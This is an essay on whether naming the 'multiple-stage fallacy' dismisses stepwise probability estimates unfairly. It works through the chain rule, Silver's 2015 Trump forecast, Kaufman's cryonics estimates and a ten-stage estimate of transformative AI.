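# Is the Multiple-Stage Fallacy a Fully General Counterargument?

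## The multiple-stage fallacy and the complaint that its name can dismiss anything

The multiple-stage fallacy is the mistake of underestimating an event's probability by listing the stages it would have to pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the dangers of artificial intelligence, coined the name in a 2016 Facebook post. People have since used it as a reply in many kinds of arguments about forecasting, including arguments about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a lasting loss of human control caused by AI.

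A stepwise estimate is a probability reached by listing stages that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities. The charge is the accusation that a particular stepwise estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy. Some people find the charge too convenient, because every stepwise estimate has stages, so a critic who dislikes a low number can always make the charge without further argument.

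### The arithmetic of a chain of events

Probability theory has an exact rule for a chain of events, the chain rule. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the conditional probability of B, assuming A has happened. The rule extends to any number of events, however they depend on each other. So a stepwise estimate that multiplies the correct probabilities gives the correct result, and multiplying is not in itself a reason to fault it.

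The difficulty is in the word "given", as an example from a participant in an online discussion of the fallacy shows. The jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, all the others are too. Somebody who gives every draw a probability of 1/3, without taking the earlier draws into account, and multiplies gets (1/3)^100, about 2 in 10^48.

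The colour of the jar is a common factor, meaning an underlying fact that makes several stages all likely or all unlikely. Real forecasts often have weaker common factors. A candidate who survives the early primaries probably has an advantage, such as a loyal following or weak rivals, that will still be there in the later ones.

Conditioning can also lower an estimate. The chance of drawing four aces in a row from a pack of cards is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725, because each ace drawn leaves fewer in the pack. Treating the draws as independent gives (1/13)^4, or about 1 in 28,600, which is more than nine times too high. Whether ignoring the connections between steps makes an estimate too low or too high depends on how the steps are connected.

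### Yudkowsky's example and his three mistakes

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each (0.5 to the sixth power is about 1.6%). By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prices on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, implied 74%.

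Yudkowsky's definition is close to the description above. Someone lists several stages, assigns each a probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets "a small final answer". He then named three mistakes that he thought were usually involved.

The error Yudkowsky put first is multiplying the wrong probabilities. Each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had instead pictured Trump as he looked in the summer of 2015 and asked how that Trump would do in the following spring's delegate race. Knowing the chain rule, as Silver certainly did, doesn't always prevent this error. Yudkowsky added that people who only imagine a surprising success revise their picture of the world much less than people who watch it happen.

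Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages gives 1/16. Multiplying that by the market's 74% for the last two stages, instead of his 25%, raises his estimate from 1.6% to about 4.6%, which is roughly three times as high but still a long shot. This correction may be a little generous to Yudkowsky, since the bettors of March 2016 knew how Trump had cleared the first four stages. A forecaster in August 2015 could only have averaged over all the ways he might have done it, some of which would have left him in a much weaker position. Still, that average seems unlikely to be as low as 25%.

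Another mistake is to leave out alternative routes. A product gives the probability that every stage on the list happens. If the event can also come about with one of the stages missing, the product is too low even when each number in it is right. Suppose a stage has a 50% chance of happening, the event has a 50% chance if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The product of the two halves is 25%, but the event's probability is 35%, because another 10% comes in by the side door. (The same bookkeeping can go wrong in the opposite direction, when someone inflates a risk by counting up many paths to it.)

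Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a fuller wiki entry on the same idea, treats the case differently. Silver's last stage was an "endgame" at the party convention. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight, so one of the six hurdles turned out to be optional. This could equally be called a conditioning mistake, because a candidate who already holds a majority of the delegates is almost certain to win the convention. The mistakes overlap, so a critic who has found a bad number may have some choice about which mistake to call it.

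People who want to seem suitably uncertain also tend to give middling probabilities, well away from 0 and 1, which can make the product of a long chain far too low. If an event with a true probability of 90% is split into 24 stages, the stages must average about 99.6% each for the product to be right. Someone who gives each stage 95%, which sounds confident enough, ends up at 29%. Ten stages at 80% come to 11%. Finer splitting should raise each stage's probability towards 1, and if the estimator doesn't raise them, each added stage lowers the answer. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. To match the markets in March 2016, Silver would have needed something like 90% for one of the two remaining stages and 80% for the other, and anyone who had written those numbers down in advance would have looked reckless.

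When the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, reposted the essay, a commenter objected that overconfidence is far more common than excessive caution, so the essay warns against the wrong error. Others replied that caution about each stage produces an extreme, and therefore overconfident, probability for the whole. That reply seems right, but it leaves open how often this happens, and Yudkowsky gave two examples but no count of cases.

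Yudkowsky added to his point about middling probabilities that a skeptic who wants a low answer will feel tempted to list more stages. Whoever makes the list chooses the number of stages, and the chain rule doesn't determine where to stop.

### What a fully general counterargument is

The complaint against the charge borrows the phrase "Fully General Counterargument", which Yudkowsky himself had introduced nine years earlier in his April 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. The essay argues that learning about errors of reasoning can make people reason worse, because it gives them new ways to attack whatever they already dislike. It cites experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people with more political knowledge were more prone to pick holes selectively in evidence that went against them. Yudkowsky also describes telling an acquaintance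 how clever people use their cleverness to defend what they already believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man shook his head, sighed and accused him of being a "sophisticated arguer", without pointing to any particular argument or flaw. Yudkowsky wrote that the man had "acquired yet another Fully General Counterargument".

The entry *Fully general counterargument* on the rationality forum LessWrong defines the term as an argument that can discount any conclusion the arguer does not like. The entry considers such arguments harmful because people who use them against all unwelcome evidence never have to change their minds. A later LessWrong post, *List of Fully General Counterarguments*, adds that people can do this without realizing it. An objection that a critic could raise equally well against any conclusion, true or false, gives no evidence about whether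 a particular conclusion is true.

The acquaintance's accusation could have been true, since some people are sophisticated arguers and the bias he had in mind is real. But his use of it was empty because he could have made the same accusation whatever Yudkowsky had said.

Some knowledge is harder to misuse in this way. In the discussion under *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a LessWrong reposting of the 2007 essay, a commenter observed that it is easy to think of a bias to accuse an opponent of, and that the accusation will look relevant to an audience even if it is false. The commenter struggled to imagine doing the same with mathematics. The multiple-stage fallacy combines mathematical objections with claims about bias. "You used P(C) where you needed P(C given A and B)" is a mathematical objection to an identifiable number. "People's probabilities drift toward the middle"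 and "skeptics like to add stages" are claims about human weakness that could be made against the author of any stepwise estimate.

### The complaint

The complaint is that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" seems to fit every stepwise estimate, because they all have stages. A critic can therefore apply it without saying which stage is too pessimistic, which link between stages the author missed, or which other route the author left out. Used like that, a critic can make the same charge against an estimate that is exactly right as against one that is far too low.

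The complaint dates from when the fallacy was named. Besides Silver, Yudkowsky's post criticized a blog post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated his chances of being revived by cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and said that it committed both of the first two mistakes at great length, but he did not single out any of Kaufman's numbers.

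Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that his figures were conditional and that he had said so in a footnote to the original. For instance, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had left out alternative routes because he thought one route far likelier than the rest. He put the obvious alternative, physical revival without scanning the brain, at under 0.1%. He partly conceded the point about middling probabilities, because the catch-all "other" categories in his first version had added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he had since corrected. In response to the charge of motivated skepticism, he said he had wanted cryonics to work.

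One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the fallacy lies in breaking an event into stages or in making the particular mistakes on Yudkowsky's list, and thought that the name "seems to encourage equivocation" between the two. This commenter said that Yudkowsky had at least criticized Silver for particular mistakes, but seemed to fault Kaufman merely for using stages. Another wrote that calling something a fallacy makes it easier to point to an example and imply that it is bad, with no apparent need to justify that.

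Yudkowsky's wording gives the complaint some support. He lists specific mistakes, but he ends the post by saying that he has never used this style of reasoning and doesn't recommend it, and in the version that Arbital quotes he calls it "a doomed methodology". Taken at face value, these statements rule out even careful stepwise estimates, which is hard to defend. Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely predict how many visitors will become customers by estimating each step and multiplying, and that this does much better than guessing the overall rate. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

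Yudkowsky's objection to the stepwise method has the same form as the complaint against him. According to the Arbital entry, the alleged problem is that one can use the method to make almost any proposition look improbable, "including things that actually happen". A motivated skeptic can do this by adding enough stages, and a motivated critic can dismiss any skeptic who has used stages by naming the fallacy. Both accusations can be fair in a given case, but neither is useful until someone checks the probabilities.

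### A faulty argument and a false conclusion

Even a correct charge of the multiple-stage fallacy may prove less than the critic wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* notes that in popular use a fallacy is often a false belief that many people hold, while scholars mostly mean a deceptively bad argument. The multiple-stage fallacy is a bad argument in this sense, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. A critic who shows that a stepwise estimate neglected a common factor has shown only that the estimate gives poor support to its low number. Concluding that the event is therefore likely is another mistake, which logicians call the argument from fallacy. The philosopher William Lycan described a cruder relative, in which the critic treats the other side's fallacy as obvious and never shows that there was any error, which is more or less what Kaufman's defenders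 objected to.

In Silver's case, Yudkowsky allowed that a low prior probability "might not have been crazy", since Trump's rise surprised a great many people, but he criticized the figures for the last two stages. Silver published a long post-mortem in May 2016, after Trump had effectively won the nomination. According to *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016), a response by a rival election forecaster, Silver admitted that he had "acted like a pundit" and built no real statistical model, and thought in hindsight that he should have started Trump at 10 to 12%. That revised figure was several times his original 2%, but it still made Trump a clear underdog.

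## First check: which mistake does the critic name?

Critics use the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for two different charges. The first is that an estimate was made by listing stages and multiplying their probabilities. This is true of every stepwise estimate, so the person who made the estimate can't deny it and has no number to correct. The second is that a particular stage was given too low a probability, such as 50%, and the critic explains why somebody who has reached that stage would do much better. Anyone can check this charge by examining the stage, so it can turn out to be wrong.

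A long chain of stages might still be a reason for some suspicion, if people who build such chains usually end up with estimates that are too low. But that is a generalization about estimators, and nobody can use it to correct a particular estimate.

### What the critic has to produce

A critic who alleges poor conditioning has to name a stage and say what the estimator should have learned from the success of the earlier ones, as Yudkowsky did for Silver's last two stages. The estimator can answer that the number is already conditional, and the best way to show this is to give the unconditional number beside it, so readers can see the difference. The estimator can also argue that the earlier successes are weaker evidence than the critic thinks, perhaps because luck would explain them just as well. Sometimes passing the earlier stages even makes the next one harder, as when a project has spent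 most of its money getting that far.

For a missed route, the critic has to describe the route and say roughly how likely it is, because its probability adds to the product. If the stepwise estimate is 2%, a neglected route with a probability of 0.1% hardly changes it, but one with a probability of 10% raises the total to 12%. The estimator might reply that the route is much less likely than that, or that it runs through the same bottleneck as the main one. He might also have counted it already, by defining the stage's failure as "this goes wrong and nothing else makes up for it".

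A critic who objects to middling probabilities has to name a stage whose probability should be near 1 and give a reason, such as a record of similar cases. People's reluctance to say 99% is a good reason to look for such a stage, but it doesn't identify one. The estimator can answer with data or argue that the uncertainty is real. For example, each toss of a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, so the chance of seven heads in seven tosses really is 1 in 128.

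Once the critic has named a stage and a better number, we can calculate how much the correction changes the estimate. Raising a stage from 80% to 99% multiplies the whole estimate by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24. A critic who thinks an event is 50% likely would need about eighteen corrections of that size to get there from a stepwise estimate of 1%. Raising a single stage from 10% to 50% multiplies the estimate by five, so one good objection to a very pessimistic stage can raise the estimate more than six objections to stages at 80%.

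### Kaufman's estimate

The first dispute over the name, about Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate, is a good test case for this check because he published all his numbers and many people argued with them. He posted the estimate on his blog as *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) and three days later on LessWrong as *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011). He was deciding whether to sign up, which would cost about $300 a year. People at LessWrong meetups had told him the chance of revival was 1 in 2, and a friend had guessed less than 1 in a million, but none of them had given reasons. Kaufman estimated he would pay at most $10,000 a year for certain revival, so he needed a chance of at least 1 in 33.

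He then listed 31 things that could go wrong and gave each a probability, assuming nothing above it on the list had gone wrong.

| Part of the process | Failures listed | Largest single failures | Chance that something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen | 13 | The freezing process doesn't preserve enough (50%); "other" (35%) | 86% |
| Staying frozen | 7 | Everyone dies (30%); the chosen company closes (30%); "other" (30%) | 80% |
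| Revival, probably as a computer simulation | 10 | Nobody develops the technology to read the brain (50%); reading it costs too much (40%); "other" (40%) | 93% |
| Anything else | 1 | "Other" (5%) | 5% |

The chances of getting through the four parts are about 0.137, 0.199, 0.068 and 0.95. They multiply to a little under 0.0018, which is Kaufman's figure of 1 in 567.

Readers immediately objected to particular numbers, and some of them persuaded Kaufman to change his. He had at first put a 40% chance on the company making a mistake and letting him thaw. A reader pointed out that a frozen body warms up slowly, so the company doesn't have to operate perfectly. Kaufman cut the figure to 5%, which raised his overall estimate from roughly 1 in 900 to 1 in 567. He had also put a 20% chance on the brain's physical state not holding everything that makes a person who they are, partly because he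 worried about electrical activity. In the discussion under *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, someone replied that the brain's electrical activity can fall to undetectable levels and recover, and Kaufman lowered the figure to 2%.

Other objections were just as specific but weakened the estimate less. One commenter pointed out that 86% was far above the rate at which freezings actually go wrong. Kaufman answered that the 86% included things nobody can check yet, such as whether the process preserves enough, and things that might become problems later, such as a ban. Without those and the "other" entry, his numbers give about a 40% chance of failure. The same commenter called the entry for a company running out of capacity a false conjunction, since cryonics companies have taken each other's patients before. Kaufman had missed that route, but the entry was only 1%, so removing it changes almost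 nothing.

The commenter also complained that this kind of analysis "can only go downwards", since each added step lowers the answer. Kaufman replied that details usually lower an estimate because people start out too optimistic. He may be right, but neither remark gave him a figure to change.

### The revised model

In December 2012 Kaufman went through a shorter list of 24 questions with five other people on a bus home from a LessWrong gathering. Each person settled on an answer before anyone spoke. He published the results as *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012). His own estimate had dropped to 1 in 1,500. The others' estimates were 1 in 44, 1 in 23, 1 in 9, 1 in 5 and 65%, the last from someone he called Kelly.

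The same 24 stages gave one person 65% and another less than 0.1%. Kelly's stages must have averaged about 98% each, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a long list lowers everybody's answer. Kaufman remarked that people had been quite willing to give near-zero chances of failure, and that dropping most of the questions would have left their totals unchanged. These were a few acquaintances who heard one another's answers while giving their own, so they are weak evidence about people in general. But their answers do show that Kaufman's result came from the probabilities he gave, not simply from the number of questions.

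Most of the gap between his estimate and the others' came from one stage. He now gave a 95% chance that freezing preserves too little, while the others gave 0% to 60%. A neuroscientist's comment had persuaded him that freezing irretrievably loses important details of the connections between brain cells. If he had kept his 2011 figure of 50% for that stage, his result would have been ten times higher, or 1 in 150.

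Yudkowsky commented on this model more than three years before he named the fallacy, and his comment included a charge of each kind. Under the LessWrong copy of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he called the list a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick", meaning that people give a category a higher total probability when it is divided into smaller parts. He said he could make success sound almost certain by lumping the failures together and splitting up the routes to success. This charge is about form, and it applies to Kelly's list as much as to Kaufman's. Kaufman asked which routes to success Yudkowsky would add, and offered to put any serious ones into the model.

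Yudkowsky's other charge was that the neuroscientist did not understand what it would take for the information in a brain to be gone. In the argument that followed, his side held that the neuroscientist had described damage that is hard to repair, when the question was whether two different brains could end up in the same frozen state. If they can't, a sufficiently advanced technology might still work out which brain it had been. Others answered that the neuroscientist had plainly been talking about lost information. The two sides didn't settle this, but it concerned the stage that mattered most, and settling it in Yudkowsky's favor could have raised Kaufman's estimate tenfold.

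### What the 2016 charge got right

In his 2016 post, Yudkowsky linked to the 2011 list, not the revised one. He brought up all three mistakes without tying any of them to a specific stage, so other people had to work out where they might be.

As stated, the accusation about conditioning was wrong. Kaufman said in his footnote that the figures were conditional, and some of them clearly were. In *Cryonics Probabilties*, his spreadsheet of his own and other people's estimates, one version of his figures gives a 40% chance that all cryonics companies go out of business and a 10% chance that his own does. A reader objected that this was impossible, because one company is more likely to fail than all of them. Kaufman answered that the 10% was the chance if the others had not all failed. Without that condition, the chance that his company fails would be at least 46%.

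The same spreadsheet has what looks like a lapse elsewhere. It gives a 40% chance that nobody develops the technology to run a person in simulation, assuming that somebody has already extracted the information from the brain. A note beside it, with Kaufman's initials, asks why anyone would extract the information if that technology didn't exist. That is a good question, and it suggests that the 40% should be much lower. Lowering it to 5% would raise the estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

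The best defence of Yudkowsky came from a commenter under his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argued that it is easier to call probabilities conditional than to condition them properly. Kaufman's 2011 figures implied only about a 3% chance that he would be properly frozen and stay that way. The commenter argued that if this happened, Kaufman should be astonished and look for an explanation, such as cryonics having become big and successful. In that world, nine of the ten ways that revival could fail would be less likely. The commenter thought that properly conditioning about 30 events on one another was daunting and that Kaufman had probably made a mistake, though not necessarily a "horrendously wrong" estimate.

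This is a charge about content, since it identifies a common factor, the stages it affects and the direction of the error. If those nine failures were each half as likely as Kaufman said, the chance of getting through the revival stages would rise from about 7% to about 30%, and the whole estimate from 1 in 567 to about 1 in 130. Halving is only a guess, and success with freezing could have other explanations, such as a process that works better than Kaufman expected. Kaufman accepted the general point, calling the difficulty of taking imagined surprises into account "a real downside to this kind of modeling" and a reason to take its predictions less seriously.

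The charge about alternative routes is weaker. Kaufman put physical revival at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the brain during freezing are toxic. If that were the probability of the whole route, it wouldn't justify ignoring the route, because his revised total was only about 0.07%. But he seems to have meant the chance of that one step. The route would also need the freezing and storage to go well, so its overall probability would be much smaller.

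A passenger on the bus had proposed a stranger route, in which being frozen makes it more likely that the person will be copied into other universes. The passenger put this at about 1 in 100, which would be fifteen times Kaufman's total. Kaufman thought it even less likely than physical revival. It is hard to know how anyone would settle that disagreement, but the passenger had at least named a route and given it a probability, as a critic should.

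The accusation about middling probabilities fits the 2011 list best. Its four "other" entries gave failure chances of 35%, 30%, 40% and 5%, which together cut the estimate to about a quarter of the 1 in 147 it would otherwise have been. In 2011 a reader regrouped the list and showed how much probability sat under "other". One of the list author's defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum also thought these entries too large, but doubted that this was one of the errors Yudkowsky meant. It seems close enough to count, since each "other" entry is a stage where the chance of getting through probably should have been nearer to 1.

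The accusation fits the revised model much less well, because that model's most important number was 95%. The economist Robin Hanson's estimate in the same spreadsheet is a better target. He split cryonics into ten stages and gave nine of them 80% and the other 50%, for a result of 1 in 15. Nine identical numbers look more like a default than nine separate judgments. Even so, a critic would have to say which of them should be higher. Raising three of them to 98%, for example, would change Hanson's result to about 1 in 8.

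If we apply both of the better objections to the 2011 list, deleting every "other" entry and halving the revival failures that the commenter had in mind, the estimate becomes about 1 in 45. That is more than twelve times Kaufman's original figure, so his estimate had real faults. But it is still below the 1 in 33 threshold he had set before building the model, so he would have made the same decision. Yudkowsky's word "ridiculous" seems too strong, especially since, years earlier, readers had found the largest of these faults and Kaufman had mostly fixed it.

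Kaufman also thought two examples were too few to show that the method itself misleads people, and he asked for more cases, successful or not, before anyone called it a fallacy. His request concerns the charge about form, so a single cryonics estimate, good or bad, couldn't have answered it.

### The "multiple stage fallacy fallacy"

In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had identified real mistakes in treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly, but that others on the site had too often "latched onto the name" without looking for the actual mistake.

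The replies suggest that this happens easily. One reader had been suspicious of the whole idea, since multiplying probabilities seems unavoidable in careful reasoning, and was convinced only after seeing it explained as people's reluctance to give extreme numbers. Another answered that the larger problem was treating stages as independent when they aren't. Both accepted that the fallacy exists but disagreed about the main mistake. An estimator who hears only the fallacy's name has to guess whether the critic wants him to raise the probabilities of the later stages, add another route to the outcome, or change some of his 80% estimates to 99%.

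## How much a low product counts against itself when no stage is named

Some critics find no plainly wrong number in a stepwise estimate and still don't believe the total. They may be right, because a long chain can come out far too low even though each stage looks reasonable, and then nobody can name the bad stage when asked. But a reader can feel the same doubt about an accurate estimate, so we need a way to decide how much the doubt should count.

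### The charge as evidence

The usual measure of evidence is its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Here the evidence is that a critic has made the charge, and the claim is that the estimate is much too low.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that an estimate is much too low, which is odds of 2 to 3. If a critic objects to nine in ten bad estimates and also to nine in ten good ones, the likelihood ratio of his objection is 1, and the reader should still think 40%. If he objects to only three in ten good ones, the ratio is 3, the odds become 2 to 1, and the probability rises to 67%. Calling the objection a fully general counterargument means claiming that its likelihood ratio is 1, so that it should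 not change the reader's probability even when the estimate really is too low.

Readers usually can't observe a critic's habits, but they can ask which stepwise estimates he has accepted. Yudkowsky advised against the whole style of reasoning, so his readers had little reason to expect him to accept even a good estimate.

However, a reader can see without a critic that an estimate has ten stages, and that fact could be informative if estimates built this way usually come out too low. Suppose somebody collected 100 events to which people had given 2% by multiplying stages. If two of them happened, the estimates were right on average. If six happened, they were too low by a factor of three, and a reader should raise a new stepwise estimate of 2% to about 6% without examining any stage. This is the strongest case for making the charge without naming a stage, and it depends entirely on the track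 record of such estimates.

A useful record would be hard to collect. With only 50 events, each given a 2% chance, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more happening if the estimates were exactly right, and about a 5% chance of none happening if they were three times too low. The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Silver's estimate became the standard example because Trump was winning. A six-stage estimate that gave 2% to a candidate who then dropped out would not have become an example.

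Even if the method had a record of producing estimates that were too low, that would justify raising a new estimate only by as much as the past ones had been off. If they were low by a factor of three, an estimate of 0.4% would become 1.2%, so a critic who thinks the event is likely would still need an argument about the event itself.

### Errors too small to point at

Someone who has no idea about a stage will often say 50%. Three such stages give 1/8, six give 1/64 and ten give 1/1,024, so the product depends on how many stages the estimator listed and hardly at all on the subject. A reader can check for this without naming a faulty stage by asking him to judge directly how likely the first three stages are to all succeed. If he says 40% but his product for those stages is 12.5%, his estimates are inconsistent and he has to revise at least one. It might be the 40%, since people can be too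 optimistic about a plan when they don't think through its parts.

Much smaller errors can still matter. If six stages are each estimated at 0.60, their product is 4.7%. If the true value of each stage is 0.72, the right answer is 13.9%, about three times as much. Hardly anyone could show that a particular stage deserves 0.72 rather than 0.60, and correcting one stage would raise the product only to 5.6%. So it is sometimes unfair to demand that the critic name the bad stage, because the error can be spread across all of them.

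But the same arithmetic works in the other direction. If the true probability of each stage is 0.50, the true product is 1.6%, and the estimate of 4.7% is three times too high. So the fact that small errors multiply doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low.

Small errors also tend to cancel unless something pushes them in the same direction. Suppose each of the six numbers is 20% too high or 20% too low, at random. The product will be between about 0.6 and 1.3 times the right answer nearly four times in five, and all six numbers will be too low only one time in 64. So a critic who thinks every stage is somewhat too low needs a reason why the errors all go the same way, usually a factor that the stages share.

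It is fairer, then, to ask the critic to name the common factor. Suppose someone estimates a start-up's chance of getting through six rounds of fundraising. A critic might object that the estimator assumed mediocre managers in all six probabilities, and that a company that has closed three rounds probably has good ones. The critic hasn't said which probability is wrong, but the estimator can still dispute the objection, for instance by arguing that mediocre companies raise money easily in this market.

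### Shared assumptions and the rival's view

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor made a fuller argument of this kind, and claimed about 75% confidence in it. The contributor thought that critics give too much weight to alternative routes and too little to the connections between stages, and gave two reasons to expect that people will underestimate these connections in almost every stepwise estimate.

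A few general beliefs lie behind a forecaster's answers to many questions. Somebody who expects technology to change gradually will probably think both that engineers can keep advanced AI under control and that an AI which escaped control would be stopped in time. If engineers turn out to be unable to control it, that is some evidence against gradual change, and so against the belief that an escaped AI would be stopped. The contributor used this to explain Yudkowsky's point that people change their minds too little when they imagine a surprise. The contributor's explanation was that they revise the particular fact and leave the general belief alone.

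The other reason is that people often write stepwise estimates in response to someone who thinks the event is likely. Each stage that succeeds is then evidence for that person's whole view of the world. The contributor compared this to a trader who loses money betting on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday he should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if his reasons have nothing to do with the earlier ones. He has learned that other traders know something he doesn't, without learning what it is. The contributor thought this was the largest part of the multiple-stage fallacy, because it is hard to move towards a view without understanding it.

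Suppose I give equal weight to two views of a six-stage process. On one, each stage has a 90% chance of success, and on the other, each has a 50% chance. Averaging them gives 70% a stage, and 0.7 to the sixth power is 11.8%. But each success makes the optimistic view more credible, so the correct conditional probabilities rise along the chain: 70%, 76%, 81%, 84%, 87% and 88%. Their product is 27%, more than twice as high.

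The effect depends on how much the two views disagree about the stages that have been passed. If the estimator gave a stage 90% and the rival gave it 95%, passing it barely changes the odds between them. If they gave it 30% and 90%, passing it triples the odds in favor of the rival. So this argument is strongest when the estimator's early numbers are low and the rival's are high, which a reader can check without finding a faulty stage.

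The contributor also offered data from the reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on AI catastrophe, who each gave probabilities for its six stages. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of stages, reviewers who gave a higher probability to one stage tended to give a higher probability to the other. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, at least 13 would go this way about 0.4% of the time.

The contributor told readers to put almost no trust in this figure. The 15 correlations aren't independent, and the contributor wondered whether the figure would have appeared in the post if it had pointed the other way. There were only about a dozen reviewers. The contributor left one out and filled in five of another's six numbers by splitting two combined answers evenly. This made that reviewer uniformly confident, which would tend to raise the correlations. Even a solid correlation would show only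 that reviewers differ in their general outlook. A reviewer whose numbers are all high or all low may still have conditioned each one correctly.

One commenter under the post went further, claiming at least a 90% chance that any tiny product of six or more stages is a severe underestimate. The commenter gave the estimator a 90% chance of not underestimating the first probability, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the rest, and multiplied these to get an 8% chance of no underestimates. This argument, which may have been a joke, is itself a six-stage product of mostly middling probabilities. It also assumes that a single underestimate makes the product too low, though an overestimate elsewhere could offset it.

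### A theorem about ideal reasoners

The contributor's last argument was mathematical. A logical inductor is an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Suppose a fixed, reasonably fast program prints an endless series of statements, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, that are consistent with the reasoner's axioms. Write Pₙ for the reasoner's probabilities at step n. Then

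Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ given ψ₁, ψ₂, …, ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

If the reasoner assumes that everything the program has printed so far is true, it becomes almost certain of the next statement. This follows because assuming the statements is like adding them to the axioms, and a logical inductor learns to believe any quickly generated series of statements that follow from its axioms. The reasoner becomes almost certain even if no statement in the series can be proved from the others. The contributor took this to mean that ideal reasoners learn to trust a source that keeps being right, and that we should too.

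The theorem only weakly supports the claim about stepwise estimates. It describes the limit and gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't tell us how probable the sixth of six stages should be. After six correct statements, many simple programs would still fit the series, including some that print something false next. The estimator also chose the stages in the forecast, and they needn't behave like the output of one program. Most importantly, the dispute is about whether people raise their conditional probabilities enough, and a theorem about ideal reasoners can't show whether they do.

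A much older result, Laplace's rule of succession, is more useful for short chains. Suppose all the stages share one unknown success rate, and every rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. The first stage then has a 1/2 chance of success, the second has 2/3 if the first succeeds, the third has 3/4 if the first two succeed, and so on up to 6/7 for the sixth. The product is 1/7, or about 14%, compared with 1/64 for six independent stages at 50% each. For n stages, the product is 1/(n + 1) instead of 1/2ⁿ.

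Real stages rarely share one success rate. Even if six stages each had a 50% chance when taken alone, the chance that all six happen could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how they are connected. So the critic still has to address how the stages are connected in the particular case.

### What forecasters report

The contributor also said they had often seen the claim that multiplying stages gives low answers in practice, but had not seen good evidence for it. Some forecasters report the opposite. One of them, commenting on Carlsmith's report, wrote that better forecasters often break a question into steps, though the longest chain they remembered using had four. The commenter thought this works in geopolitics because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events and overreact to early signs of them. After a border clash, for example, somebody might put the chance of war at 10%.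 Asking how often clashes lead to mobilization, and how often mobilization leads to war, will usually lower that estimate.

If this is right, the low product is often the better answer, at least for questions where most alarms turn out to be false. It is less clear whether this holds for long-range questions about technology, where there are few past cases from which to estimate the conditional probabilities.

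Kaufman returned to the subject in 2023, after a commenter called a ten-stage estimate about AI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He repeated his request for more cases and wrote that making this an official fallacy had been "very premature". He added a few other multi-stage estimates, such as an attempt by Animal Charity Evaluators to predict the statistical power of a study it was planning, but still thought there were too few to decide whether the method gives worse answers than whatever people would use instead.

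The right comparison is with the same person's unaided guess, since a stepwise estimate may be too low and still be closer to the truth. The forecasters' reports don't show which method is more accurate either, because they are recollections without scores for both methods on the same questions.

### A ten-stage estimate of transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. They estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that had to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

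| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
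| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, which is what ten stages at about 58% each would give. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated criticism, writing that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had neither missed parallel routes nor failed to condition each stage on the earlier ones. For example, they said their 46% for chips and power was far higher than the estimate they would have given without assuming the earlier stages had succeeded. They also said 0.4% was much lower than they would have guessed intuitively.

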